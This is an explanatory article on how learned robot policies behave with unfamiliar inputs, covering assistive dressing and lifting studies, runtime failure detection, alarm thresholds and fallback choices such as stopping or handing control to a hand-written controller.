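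The group also tested two standard policies with real people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers tried to cooperate with the simulated robot, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. At any given level of naturalness, RIGID had found movements at least as harmful as the participants' movements. In a separate test, 15 newcomers compared RIGID's movements with those of the earlier users, and their judgements broadly agreed with the naturalness scores.

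The researcher who tried to cause failures found one of the policies easier to break, and RIGID had also rated that policy less robust. Extending an arm was enough to make the robot rotate unstably. This does not look like a blend of successful reaches, but the description alone does not rule out a fallback to one constant output, because a constant command to turn a joint could also keep a robot arm rotating.

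"Natural" in this study means similar to the movements of one simulated person, so a real person with a stiff shoulder might get a low naturalness score for a movement they make every day. He, Erickson and colleagues recommend using recordings of real people, which would help with this problem only if the recordings included people with such conditions.

### One policy for many arm poses

In the dressing study, Wang, Sun and colleagues trained on more arm poses so that fewer would be unfamiliar. They described each pose with three joint angles, one for the shoulder and two for the elbow, and divided the range of each angle into three parts, which gave 27 groups of poses. They trained a separate policy for each group by reinforcement learning, then trained a single student policy with a mix of reinforcement learning and imitation of those 27 policies.

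A student policy can average its teachers' movements when it cannot tell which teacher to follow, as with the posts of unknown width. Here the student received a point cloud of the whole arm, recorded before the sleeve covered it, so it could usually tell the poses apart. In simulation, it pulled the sleeve over an average of 68 per cent of the upper arm, compared with 34 per cent for a single policy trained directly on all the poses.

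On the manikin, the directly trained policy failed all 50 trials. It usually covered the forearm, then had trouble turning at the elbow. Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that a policy may learn some poses faster than others, and that the right path for one arm can conflict with the right path for another. A path averaged over differently bent arms could miss the turn, but the failure may instead mean that training on conflicting tasks had left the policy poorly trained. In either case, the failure is not evidence about unfamiliar poses, because the manikin's pose was within the training range and visible to the robot.

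The human study had 510 trials, 425 with the student policy and 85 with the directly trained one. The participants were 19 to 29 years old and tried to hold still. In the 85 combinations of person, pose and garment that both policies attempted, the student succeeded in 66 per cent and the directly trained policy in 1 per cent. Over all 425 of its trials, the student succeeded in 57 per cent and covered an average of 86 per cent of the arm's length. A failed trial can still add substantially to that average, because covering the forearm alone accounts for roughly half of the arm.

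Poses with sharp bends at the shoulder and elbow were the hardest. They require more complicated movements, and the cloth catches more easily. In some failures the robot got stuck, for example by moving up and down without going forward. Wang, Sun and colleagues think the cause might have been an arm pose outside the training data or some other difference between the simulated and real observations. This resembles the vehicle that kept switching between left and right until the commands cancelled out, but the causes could be different. The study does not establish whether the dressing policy was switching between two good routes.

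Other failures happened because the gripper rose too high or turned too early at the elbow. The simulated clothes stretched more than the real ones, so the policy could still succeed in training despite these mistakes. A robot can therefore fail with a familiar arm because the sleeve behaves differently than it did in training.

### Arms that move during dressing

The 2023 policy treated the arm as fixed in the position the camera first recorded. In four informal trials with one participant, the robot succeeded when a joint angle changed by 5 degrees but failed when the elbow bent inwards by 10 degrees.

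In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory, added force measurements. The camera-based policy proposed actions, and a second network predicted the force each would put on the person. The robot then took the most probable action whose predicted force was acceptable. In simulation, this reduced the average excess over the force limit from 45.45 to 2.65 in the simulator's units. The sleeve covered 74 per cent of the arm, compared with 77 per cent without the force check. The method also assumed that the arm stayed still.

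Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, dropped that assumption. Their policy receives only the visible part of the arm, together with the force at the gripper. The force changes how the network processes the point cloud. Each internal feature F becomes

F′ = γ · F + β

where separate small networks calculate γ and β from the force. A strong pull on the sleeve can therefore amplify or suppress features that the camera image alone would have activated.

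The cloth simulator could not reliably model a moving arm, so the researchers first trained the policy on still arms. They then recorded 192 attempts with eight people who moved during dressing, and used reinforcement learning on those recordings to train the policy further. Before the human study, they compared several versions of this approach in a different simulator. Each version made 1,680 attempts across 14 arm movements, four body sizes and three garments.

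| Method | Average share of the upper arm covered |
|---|---|
| Camera-based policy without further training | 36% |
| Camera-based policy with the force check of Sun and colleagues | 37% |
| Further training with the camera only | 44% |
| Further training with camera and force, by imitation | 45% |
| Training with camera and force from scratch | 49% |
| Further training with force, camera layers fixed | 49% |
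| Further training with camera and force, by reinforcement learning | 64% |

The force check had made dressing gentler when the arm was still, but it hardly helped the robot dress a moving arm. Hao and colleagues argue that the force of the next action is harder to predict when the arm may have moved by then. Imitation learning did worse than reinforcement learning, probably because the recorded attempts came from a policy that often failed.

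The human study had 12 new participants and 264 trials. People waved, rubbed their noses, scratched their heads, lowered an arm, took a bottle or used a phone while the robot pulled on the sleeve. In one condition, they improvised their movements. Neither garment had appeared in the recordings used for further training, and several of the movements were also new.

Over its 168 trials, the new policy covered an average of 85 per cent of the whole arm and 74 per cent of the upper arm. It did better than both earlier policies in the 48 combinations that all three attempted. Participants generally agreed that it had dressed them successfully, comfortably and with appropriate force. They also rated it higher for coping with their movements, but its advantage over the camera-based policy on this question was not statistically significant.

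The robot still had difficulty when participants lowered their arm. The sleeve covered only 60 per cent of the whole arm on average, compared with averages of 84 to 93 per cent for the other movements. The garment hid almost the entire arm from the camera, and some participants pulled hard on the sleeve to get their arm down. Hao and colleagues think such strong forces may have been rare in their training recordings, which used wider or stretchier sleeves. In one trial, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow.

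In another failure, a participant scratched their head and the robot turned inwards while the sleeve was still on the forearm, then moved sideways in front of the person. The stretched garment had hidden the elbow, so the policy may have acted as if the elbow were in a more usual place, as expected under shrinkage. Alternatively, it may have repeated a familiar turn at the usual moment. To distinguish these explanations, an engineer would need to compare the elbow's true position with the position at which the policy normally turns.

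The robot was also slow, taking about one second per step, and people in the earlier recordings were told to move more slowly than usual. Faster movements could put the arm in a new position before the robot had finished responding to the old one.

### People with less strength or mobility

A familiar pose can still require different help if the person cannot move as people did in the training data. Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, trained a simulated person and a robot together to put one sleeve of a hospital gown on the person. The pair succeeded in every test both when the person had no impairment and when random involuntary movements disturbed the person's arm. Success fell to 53 per cent when the arm was weak and to 57 per cent when the elbow had a restricted range of movement.

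Policies trained for a specific impairment did much better. For limited elbow movement, success rates were between 95 and 99 per cent across three parts of the range. The robot received no description of the impairment, so it had to respond to what it sensed. But part of the improvement may have come from the simulated person, who had also practised with the impairment. A real patient may have had years to adapt, or may have lost the ability only recently.

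The choice of training cases also mattered. When the researchers included arms with 60 to 100 per cent of normal strength, training favoured capable people too heavily, so they limited the range to between 10 and 60 per cent. Within that range, the weakest people were still the hardest to dress, possibly because the policies had learned more from the stronger ones. A training set with few wide posts causes the same problem.

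The reward could also make the robot too cautious. When Clegg and colleagues penalised strong contact from the start, the robot learned to hold the gown just out of the person's reach and never dressed anyone. Training the policies to complete the task first and increasing the penalty afterwards worked better. The share of attempts in which the force stayed below 50 newtons then rose from 9 to 95 per cent for a person without impairments, but only from 33 to 65 per cent for a person with muscle weakness.

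Ban and colleagues varied the person's strength in a more demanding task, in which a two-armed robot reaches under a seated person's armpits and helps them stand. A program with full information about the simulated person first produced demonstrations, and diffusion policies learned to copy them from point clouds and the robot's joint positions. One policy learned from people with full strength, another from people with a quarter of that strength, and a third from a mix, all with the same number of demonstrations. The researchers then tested the policies on four levels of strength, two of which were not in the training data.

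| Strength in training | People who stood up successfully |
|---|---|
| Full strength only | 90.3% |
| Quarter strength only | 94.0% |
| Both | 95.7% |

The mixed policy did best, but it beat the policy trained only with weak people by 1.7 percentage points, less than the variation between groups of test cases. Training with weak people seems to have prepared the robot fairly well to help stronger ones. This would make sense if stronger people can cope with extra support but weak people can't make up for too little.

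In the failures Ban and colleagues illustrate for this task, the robot does not lift the person high enough. This could happen if the policy used an average lifting height for a tall person, but a poor view of the body or a lack of examples of correcting early mistakes could also cause it. When the group tried the simulation-trained policy on a manikin with the real robot, the arms again did not reliably rise high enough. After further training on five real demonstrations, lasting less than six and a half minutes in total, the robot helped one able-bodied person to stand. This shows that the method can work outside simulation, but gives little evidence of how well it would work with patients.

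The researchers also repeated 60 simulated cases in which the person had stood up, this time with a robot that stopped lifting once its hands reached a height of one metre. By then it had raised the person by an average of 15 cm. The person did not manage to stand in any of the 60 repeated cases.

The purpose was to check that the simulated people needed help, but the result also shows that stopping can leave a person in a difficult position. Although a robot can avoid a collision by stopping in front of a post, one that stops while lifting someone may leave them off the seat without the strength to stand. The simulation is a poor guide to what a real person would do next because Ban and colleagues did not design their simulated people to recover from unusual robot behaviour.

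### An injury outside the laboratory

When a robot injures someone in public and the cause is unknown, the injury can look like evidence for a theory about learned policies. According to reports from February 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot hit a man on the nose while thrashing after a fall. A man who says he works for another robot maker attributed this to the robot's training, which he said rewards getting up no matter what.

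Neither investigators nor Unitree has reported this explanation as a finding. If it is correct, the reward used to train the robot took too little account of people nearby, and that could cause the same problem after a fall into a familiar position as easily as an unfamiliar one. The incident does not show averaging, since it would be surprising if blending several ways of standing up produced violent limb movements. Without the robot's recorded commands, nobody can tell whether its policy was extrapolating, repeating a practised movement or doing what its training had rewarded.

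## Detecting unfamiliar input and choosing a safer fallback

If software detects that the input has become too unfamiliar, the robot can switch from its learned policy to a fallback, a response that engineers chose in advance. The detector may raise the alarm too late to prevent a collision, and even if the alarm is on time, the fallback itself may cause harm.

### Two warning signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a program that runs alongside a diffusion or flow-matching policy and predicts whether the robot will fail its task. FIPER learns only from successful attempts, because failures are dangerous to collect and too varied to cover.

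One warning sign is an unfamiliar observation. The policy's first layers compress the camera images into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. FIPER passes this embedding to two small networks. The target network *g* has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same input. The predictor network *f* learns to reproduce that output on observations from successful attempts. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

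s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

For a familiar scene, *g* might output (2, −1) and *f* (2.1, −0.9), for a score of 0.14. For an unfamiliar scene, *g* might output (−3, 4) while *f*, which was never trained on anything similar, outputs (1, 1), for a score of 5.

FIPER uses the policy's embedding, so it can ignore changes that the policy also ignores, such as a different wall colour. But if the policy's first layers discard information about a thin tube, FIPER cannot detect the tube either.

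The other warning sign is uncertainty about what to do. At each decision, the policy generates between 30 and 256 action chunks from different starting noise. FIPER calculates where each would take the gripper, divides the space into cells, and measures the entropy

E = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of samples in cell *c*. It does this for every step of the chunk and adds up the results.

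Suppose half of the samples at the post have an offset of −15 cm and half +15 cm. They fill two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit, and their standard deviation is 15 cm. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight cells between −15 and +15 cm, the entropy rises to 3 bits but the standard deviation drops to about 9 cm. Judged by standard deviation, a policy with two clear routes would seem less certain than one that scatters its actions, many of them into the post. This is why Römer and colleagues use entropy.

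FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. The detectors flagged most of the successful attempts when they used single observations instead of a window.

### Setting the thresholds

FIPER sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, a way of turning a sample of past scores into a limit with a known error rate. In the simplest version, the software notes the highest score in each of M successful attempts and sorts these M values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value at position

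⌈(M + 1) · (1 − δ)⌉

where δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 attempts and a δ of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 46th value. A new successful attempt under the same conditions then has at most a 10 per cent chance of triggering an alarm at any point.

With only ten attempts, as in FIPER's two real-robot tests, the formula cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, because a lower rate would require an eleventh value. The guarantee also does not limit the number of missed failures or cover unfamiliar scenes that the policy handles well.

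### How well the alarm worked

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, a robot arm sorted blocks into boxes or stacked them, and a pusher moved a T-shaped object to a target. The researchers made some of these scenes unfamiliar by changing the objects' sizes or the target positions. In the real tests, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. Here the researchers changed how the rope or chair was placed at the start.

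| Task | Test attempts | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 75% | 57% | 32% |
| Stacking | 800 | 84% | 62% | 28% |
| T-shaped object | 300 | 98% | 44% | 32% |
| Pretzel | 20 | 100% | 70% | 33% |
| Chair | 20 | 100% | 93% | 27% |

The alarm time is a percentage of the longest permitted attempt and covers only detected failures. For the pretzel, 33 per cent means roughly the 23rd of 70 decisions. Averaged over the tasks, FIPER detected 92 per cent of failures and raised no alarm in 65 per cent of successful attempts. The balanced accuracy, which is the mean of these two rates, was 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the best of four earlier methods. Earlier methods were slightly more accurate on the sorting and stacking tasks.

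These results come from a simpler threshold that triggers sooner but lacks the mathematical guarantee. One of the guaranteed thresholds raised no alarm in 84 per cent of successful runs but detected only 72 per cent of failures, on average 47 per cent of the way through the run. The researchers also chose each method's window length and type of threshold based on its performance on these same tasks, so results might be worse on a new task.

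Some failures give no early sign. When the researchers twisted the rope about its own axis, the first camera image looked normal. The difference appeared only after the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back.

In these tests, an attempt failed only if the robot did not complete the task, so an arm that hit a mug but still put its object in the saucer would count as a success. A detector calibrated on such attempts could learn to treat the collision as normal. To prevent this, engineers would have to exclude attempts with unwanted contact from the calibration data.

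### Several good routes, or no idea

Entropy helps distinguish a policy that has several good options from one that can't handle its input, but the two can still look the same. Samples split evenly among eight good routes give 3 bits of entropy, and so do samples scattered evenly over eight cells. FIPER's time-varying thresholds help by comparing each score with scores from the same moment in successful attempts, when the policy may have faced the same choice. However, an unfamiliar layout that adds good routes could still be mistaken for one the policy can't handle.

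Disagreement between separately trained policies is just as ambiguous. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) controlled a robot arm with a group of such policies, called an ensemble, in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*. The policies disagreed strongly at the start of a reach even when the goal was familiar, which the researchers attribute to the many possible paths to the goal. The disagreement dropped quickly once the arm began to move.

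The opposite error, mistaking low entropy for a sign that the input is familiar, is more dangerous. A policy trained with squared error and no random noise always gives the same action for the same observation, so its entropy is always zero. If it also falls back to the optimal constant solution, it looks completely certain even as the scene changes. A diffusion policy can look just as certain through trajectory replay, if it produces the same recorded movement whatever the starting noise.

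FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so an entropy close to zero would suppress the alarm however unfamiliar the observation was. Römer and colleagues did not test deterministic policies. They also tested a version that raises an alarm when either score is too high, which they suggest for situations where a failure could endanger people. With a constant threshold, this version detected 93 per cent of failures, on average 20 per cent of the way through the run, but only 43 per cent of successful runs passed without a false alarm.

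An ensemble does not reliably solve the problem either, because policies trained on the same recordings with the same loss have the same optimal constant solution, so they could all drift towards it and agree. A Gaussian output should give a better warning because its constant solution has a large standard deviation, about 12.5 cm in the corridor with the post and walls.

### Making caution the default answer

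If a network tends to return to a constant answer, engineers can try to make that answer a safe one. Kang and colleagues tested this with image classification. A program earned 1 point for naming the object correctly, lost 4 for a wrong name, and received 0 for abstaining. Naming the object is worthwhile only if the probability *p* of being right satisfies

p · 1 − (1 − p) · 4 > 0

which means that *p* must exceed 80 per cent.

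One network learned to predict the reward for every possible answer, including abstaining, and the program chose the answer with the highest predicted reward. A correct name earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4. With ten equally common kinds of object, the best constant prediction is therefore 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 4 = −3.5 points for each name and 0 for abstaining. As the images become less familiar and the predictions approach these constants, the program should abstain.

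The other network was an ordinary classifier trained to predict the correct name. Abstaining was never the correct label in its training data, so its constant solution assigns a probability of 10 per cent to each of the ten names and zero to abstaining.

The two programs earned similar rewards on familiar images from four datasets. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the classifier, which almost never abstained. Kang and colleagues also used the unfamiliar test images to adjust a classifier, and let it abstain below the best confidence threshold. The reward predictor came fairly close to this ideal without access to those images. They do not claim to have found the best method, and the ordinary classifier might have done better with its own confidence threshold.

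Whether a robot's default response to unfamiliar input is safe depends on the training scenes as well as the penalties. Suppose a robot predicts the rewards for driving ahead and for stopping, with 1 point for getting through, −4 for a collision and 0 for stopping. If half of the training corridors are blocked, driving ahead has an average reward of 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 4 = −1.5, so the default is to stop. If only one corridor in ten is blocked, the average is 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 4 = 0.5, so the default is to drive ahead, possibly into the unfamiliar obstacle. Engineers could correct this by adding more blocked corridors to the training data or raising the collision penalty.

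The image experiment also gave abstaining a fixed value of zero and ended after one answer, whereas a robot that stops still has to do something next.

### Random actions outside the demonstrations

Some policies are designed to act at random in unfamiliar states. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy for reinforcement learning that starts from demonstrations. It trains the policy by behaviour cloning, then improves it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the cloned version. In states the demonstrations never reached, an ordinary cloned network gives arbitrary actions, and the penalty would keep the robot close to them. If the cloned policy instead gives every action the same probability in those states, the penalty encourages the robot to try all of them.

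To achieve this, the network ends in a layer with uncertain weights. For one part of the action, the output before the final limit is

z = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) is a list of features of the state *s* and the weights *w* follow a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how uncertain they are and how they vary together. The output then has a mean of μ · φ(s) and a variance of φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s). Before training, μ is zero and the variance is the same for every state. Periodic functions keep the length of φ(s) roughly constant, so an extreme state does not produce an extreme output.

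Training adjusts the weights for the features that familiar states produce. A sufficiently unfamiliar state produces a different pattern of features, for which the mean stays near zero and the variance near its starting value. A final tanh function then makes the actions approximately uniform between −1 and 1. This is only approximate with a finite number of features, and it can fail if earlier layers turn an unfamiliar scene into familiar features.

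The random actions are meant to aid exploration during training, not safety. This network clearly outperformed a standard one in six of eleven simulated manipulation tasks. Palenicek and colleagues did not test whether random actions protect a robot or a person from unfamiliar obstacles. At the post, an offset drawn evenly from −25 to +25 cm would cause a collision 40 per cent of the time.

This policy's action distribution is wide in unfamiliar states, so the spread could still serve as a warning signal. But a robot that always uses the centre of the distribution would output a constant zero instead of random actions. A zero would keep the robot still if the actions are joint velocities, but would drive it into the post if they are offsets from the post.

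### Handing over to a hand-written controller

Rana and colleagues used their ensemble to decide how much control to give a second controller, written by hand. Each of the two proposes a bell curve of actions. The program combines them into one curve with the centre

a = (μ_p · σ_c² + μ_c · σ_p²) / (σ_p² + σ_c²)

where μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's actions, and μ_c and σ_c are those of the controller's actions. The more the policies disagree, the larger σ_p becomes and the more weight the controller gets. To obtain σ_c, the program adds simulated sensor noise to the controller's input many times and measures how much its action varies. A minimum value, set by the engineer, stops the controller from taking over completely.

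Suppose the controller's target is to pass the post at +15 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. Half of the policies output −15 cm and half +15 cm, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Their combined mean is 0 cm and their variance is 2² + 15² = 229 cm². Weighting the controller's target and the policies' mean by their inverse variances gives (0 · 16 + 15 · 229)/245, or about +14 cm, which is safe.

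If all the policies agree on −15 cm, the ensemble's variance drops to 4 and the combined centre is (−15 · 16 + 15 · 4)/20 = −9 cm. The robot hits the post although both proposals were safe. The formula averages the two proposals, so it can recreate mode averaging when the policy and the controller prefer different sides. Rana and colleagues blended the actions because abrupt switching had produced jerky movements in earlier work. Switching with hysteresis would avoid the collision here.

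Their real-world results were nevertheless good. They trained policies in simulated arenas, then sent a wheeled robot along two routes through a cluttered office whose obstacles had quite different outlines from the simulated ones. A policy alone collided on both routes. The controller alone completed both but took 274 and 277 seconds, because it tended to swing back and forth between obstacles. The combination took 135 and 117 seconds. The ensemble's uncertainty was high at a place where the policy alone had failed, and the controller had more influence there.

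In a test with a robot arm, the policy alone reached 78.6 per cent of goals, while the controller alone and the two combined each reached 98.2 per cent. For goals outside the training region, the policy alone often made the arm hit itself or move erratically. On the wheeled robot, the policy alone also reversed erratically among unfamiliar obstacles. These movements do not look like a fallback to one constant action.

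The method needs a controller that works where the policy fails. Engineers can write one for driving to a point or reaching for a position, but writing one for pulling a sleeve over a bent elbow is much harder. Like a safety filter, the controller cannot avoid an obstacle that its sensors miss.

### Returning to a known movement

Another type of policy guides the robot back towards familiar movements after a disturbance. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, train policies whose paths always converge. If two attempts start at different positions, the distance between them after *t* seconds is at most

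α · e^(−γ·t) · (their starting distance)

where γ is the contraction rate and α is a constant. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5 per second, a robot that starts 40 cm from a recorded path, which the policy reproduces exactly, is at most 15 cm away from it after two seconds and 5 cm after four. If α is larger than 1, the distance may grow before it shrinks.

This is a stronger property than ordinary stability, which only ensures that the robot eventually reaches the goal, possibly by a very different route. The network's structure guarantees convergence for any weights, even after poor training. Abyaneh and colleagues report substantially better recovery from unfamiliar starting positions in simulated manipulation and navigation. The guarantee covers the path the policy plans, and a separate controller must make the robot follow it.

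The policy receives the robot's own state and nothing about its surroundings. Returning to the recorded path can be the right response when someone pushes the arm aside, but if the arm is off its path because an obstacle now stands there, the same response brings it back to the obstacle.

Abyaneh and colleagues' training loss can also favour an average. It compares the planned path with every demonstration, giving more weight to those that began nearby. If the robot starts halfway between a left-hand and a right-hand demonstration, the two have equal weight, and the squared error is lowest for the path midway between them, which hits the post.

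### Is it safe to stop?

"Stop when unsure" sounds like a fallback that would suit any robot. Whether it is safe depends on what the robot is doing.

Stopping is often a good choice for an arm above a table, because the motors or brakes can hold it in place while a person checks the scene. But the alarm must come early enough for the arm to stop. If the gripper moves at 0.5 metres per second, the software takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and the arm slows at 2 metres per second squared, the gripper travels 5 cm before braking and about 6 cm while braking, or about 11 cm in total. An alarm 8 cm from someone's hand would be too late. If the arm is already pressing a hand against the table, holding still keeps the hand trapped, so the arm must back off or yield. Cutting the power could let the arm or its load fall.

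A walking biped cannot simply freeze its joints. In a simple model with all the mass at a height *h* on a light leg, a robot moving at speed *v* can come to rest only if it puts its foot

v · √(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where *g* is gravitational acceleration. At 0.5 metres per second and a height of 80 cm, this is about 14 cm. If the foot on the ground reaches only 10 cm ahead, the robot must take another step or it will fall forward.

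A biped therefore needs a walking controller that keeps working during the stop. If only the navigation input is unfamiliar, the software on a humanoid like that of Compton and colleagues could set the commanded speed to zero and let the separate walking network bring the robot to rest. That option is unreliable if the ground is unfamiliar to the walking network. The robot might then need a simpler balance controller that uses only its joint and rotation sensors, or a way to fall away from people.

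Stopping can be harmful when a robot is holding up a person, as in Ban and colleagues' interrupted lifts. The right response depends on the stage of the lift. Before the robot takes any weight, it can withdraw. Early in the lift, it may be able to lower the person back onto the seat if the seat is still there. Near the end, it may be safer to finish slowly or hold the person steady until help arrives.

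Each of these options requires a working controller and some reliable information. To lower someone when it can't reliably interpret its camera images, the robot might have to use force sensors and the recorded path of the lift so far. Engineers need to test the fallback from the states in which alarms occur, because one that works only in familiar positions won't work when it is needed.

Robots can also respond in stages. Rana and colleagues describe earlier work by Kahn and colleagues in which a robot slowed down where its network was uncertain. Slowing down gives the sensors time to collect more views and shortens the stopping distance, and a false alarm disrupts the work less than it would if the robot stopped completely. Slowing down helps less when a person is already falling.

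### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 tasks and its detector matches FIPER's average rates, flagging 92 per cent of failures and 35 per cent of successes. On average, it would flag 4.6 of the 5 failures and about 33 of the 95 successes, so only about 12 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. Römer and colleagues deliberately included many unfamiliar scenes, so false alarms could be less common in everyday use. But even if the detector flagged only 5 per cent of successes, about half its alarms would be false.

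If the robot lifts people and its only fallback is to stop, about 38 of 100 lifts end partway, whereas 5 would have failed without the detector. Although the detector performs as measured, it makes the robot much worse at lifting people.

Engineers can decide whether a robot should act on an alarm by comparing the expected harm of ignoring it with that of the fallback. Suppose a failure causes 100 points of harm and the fallback always prevents it. If 12 per cent of alarms are genuine, ignoring an alarm causes 12 points of harm on average. Stopping an arm above an empty table might cause 1 point, so the robot should stop. Leaving a person half lifted might cause 50, so it should continue. If the robot can instead lower the person safely, with 5 points of harm, it should act on the same alarm.
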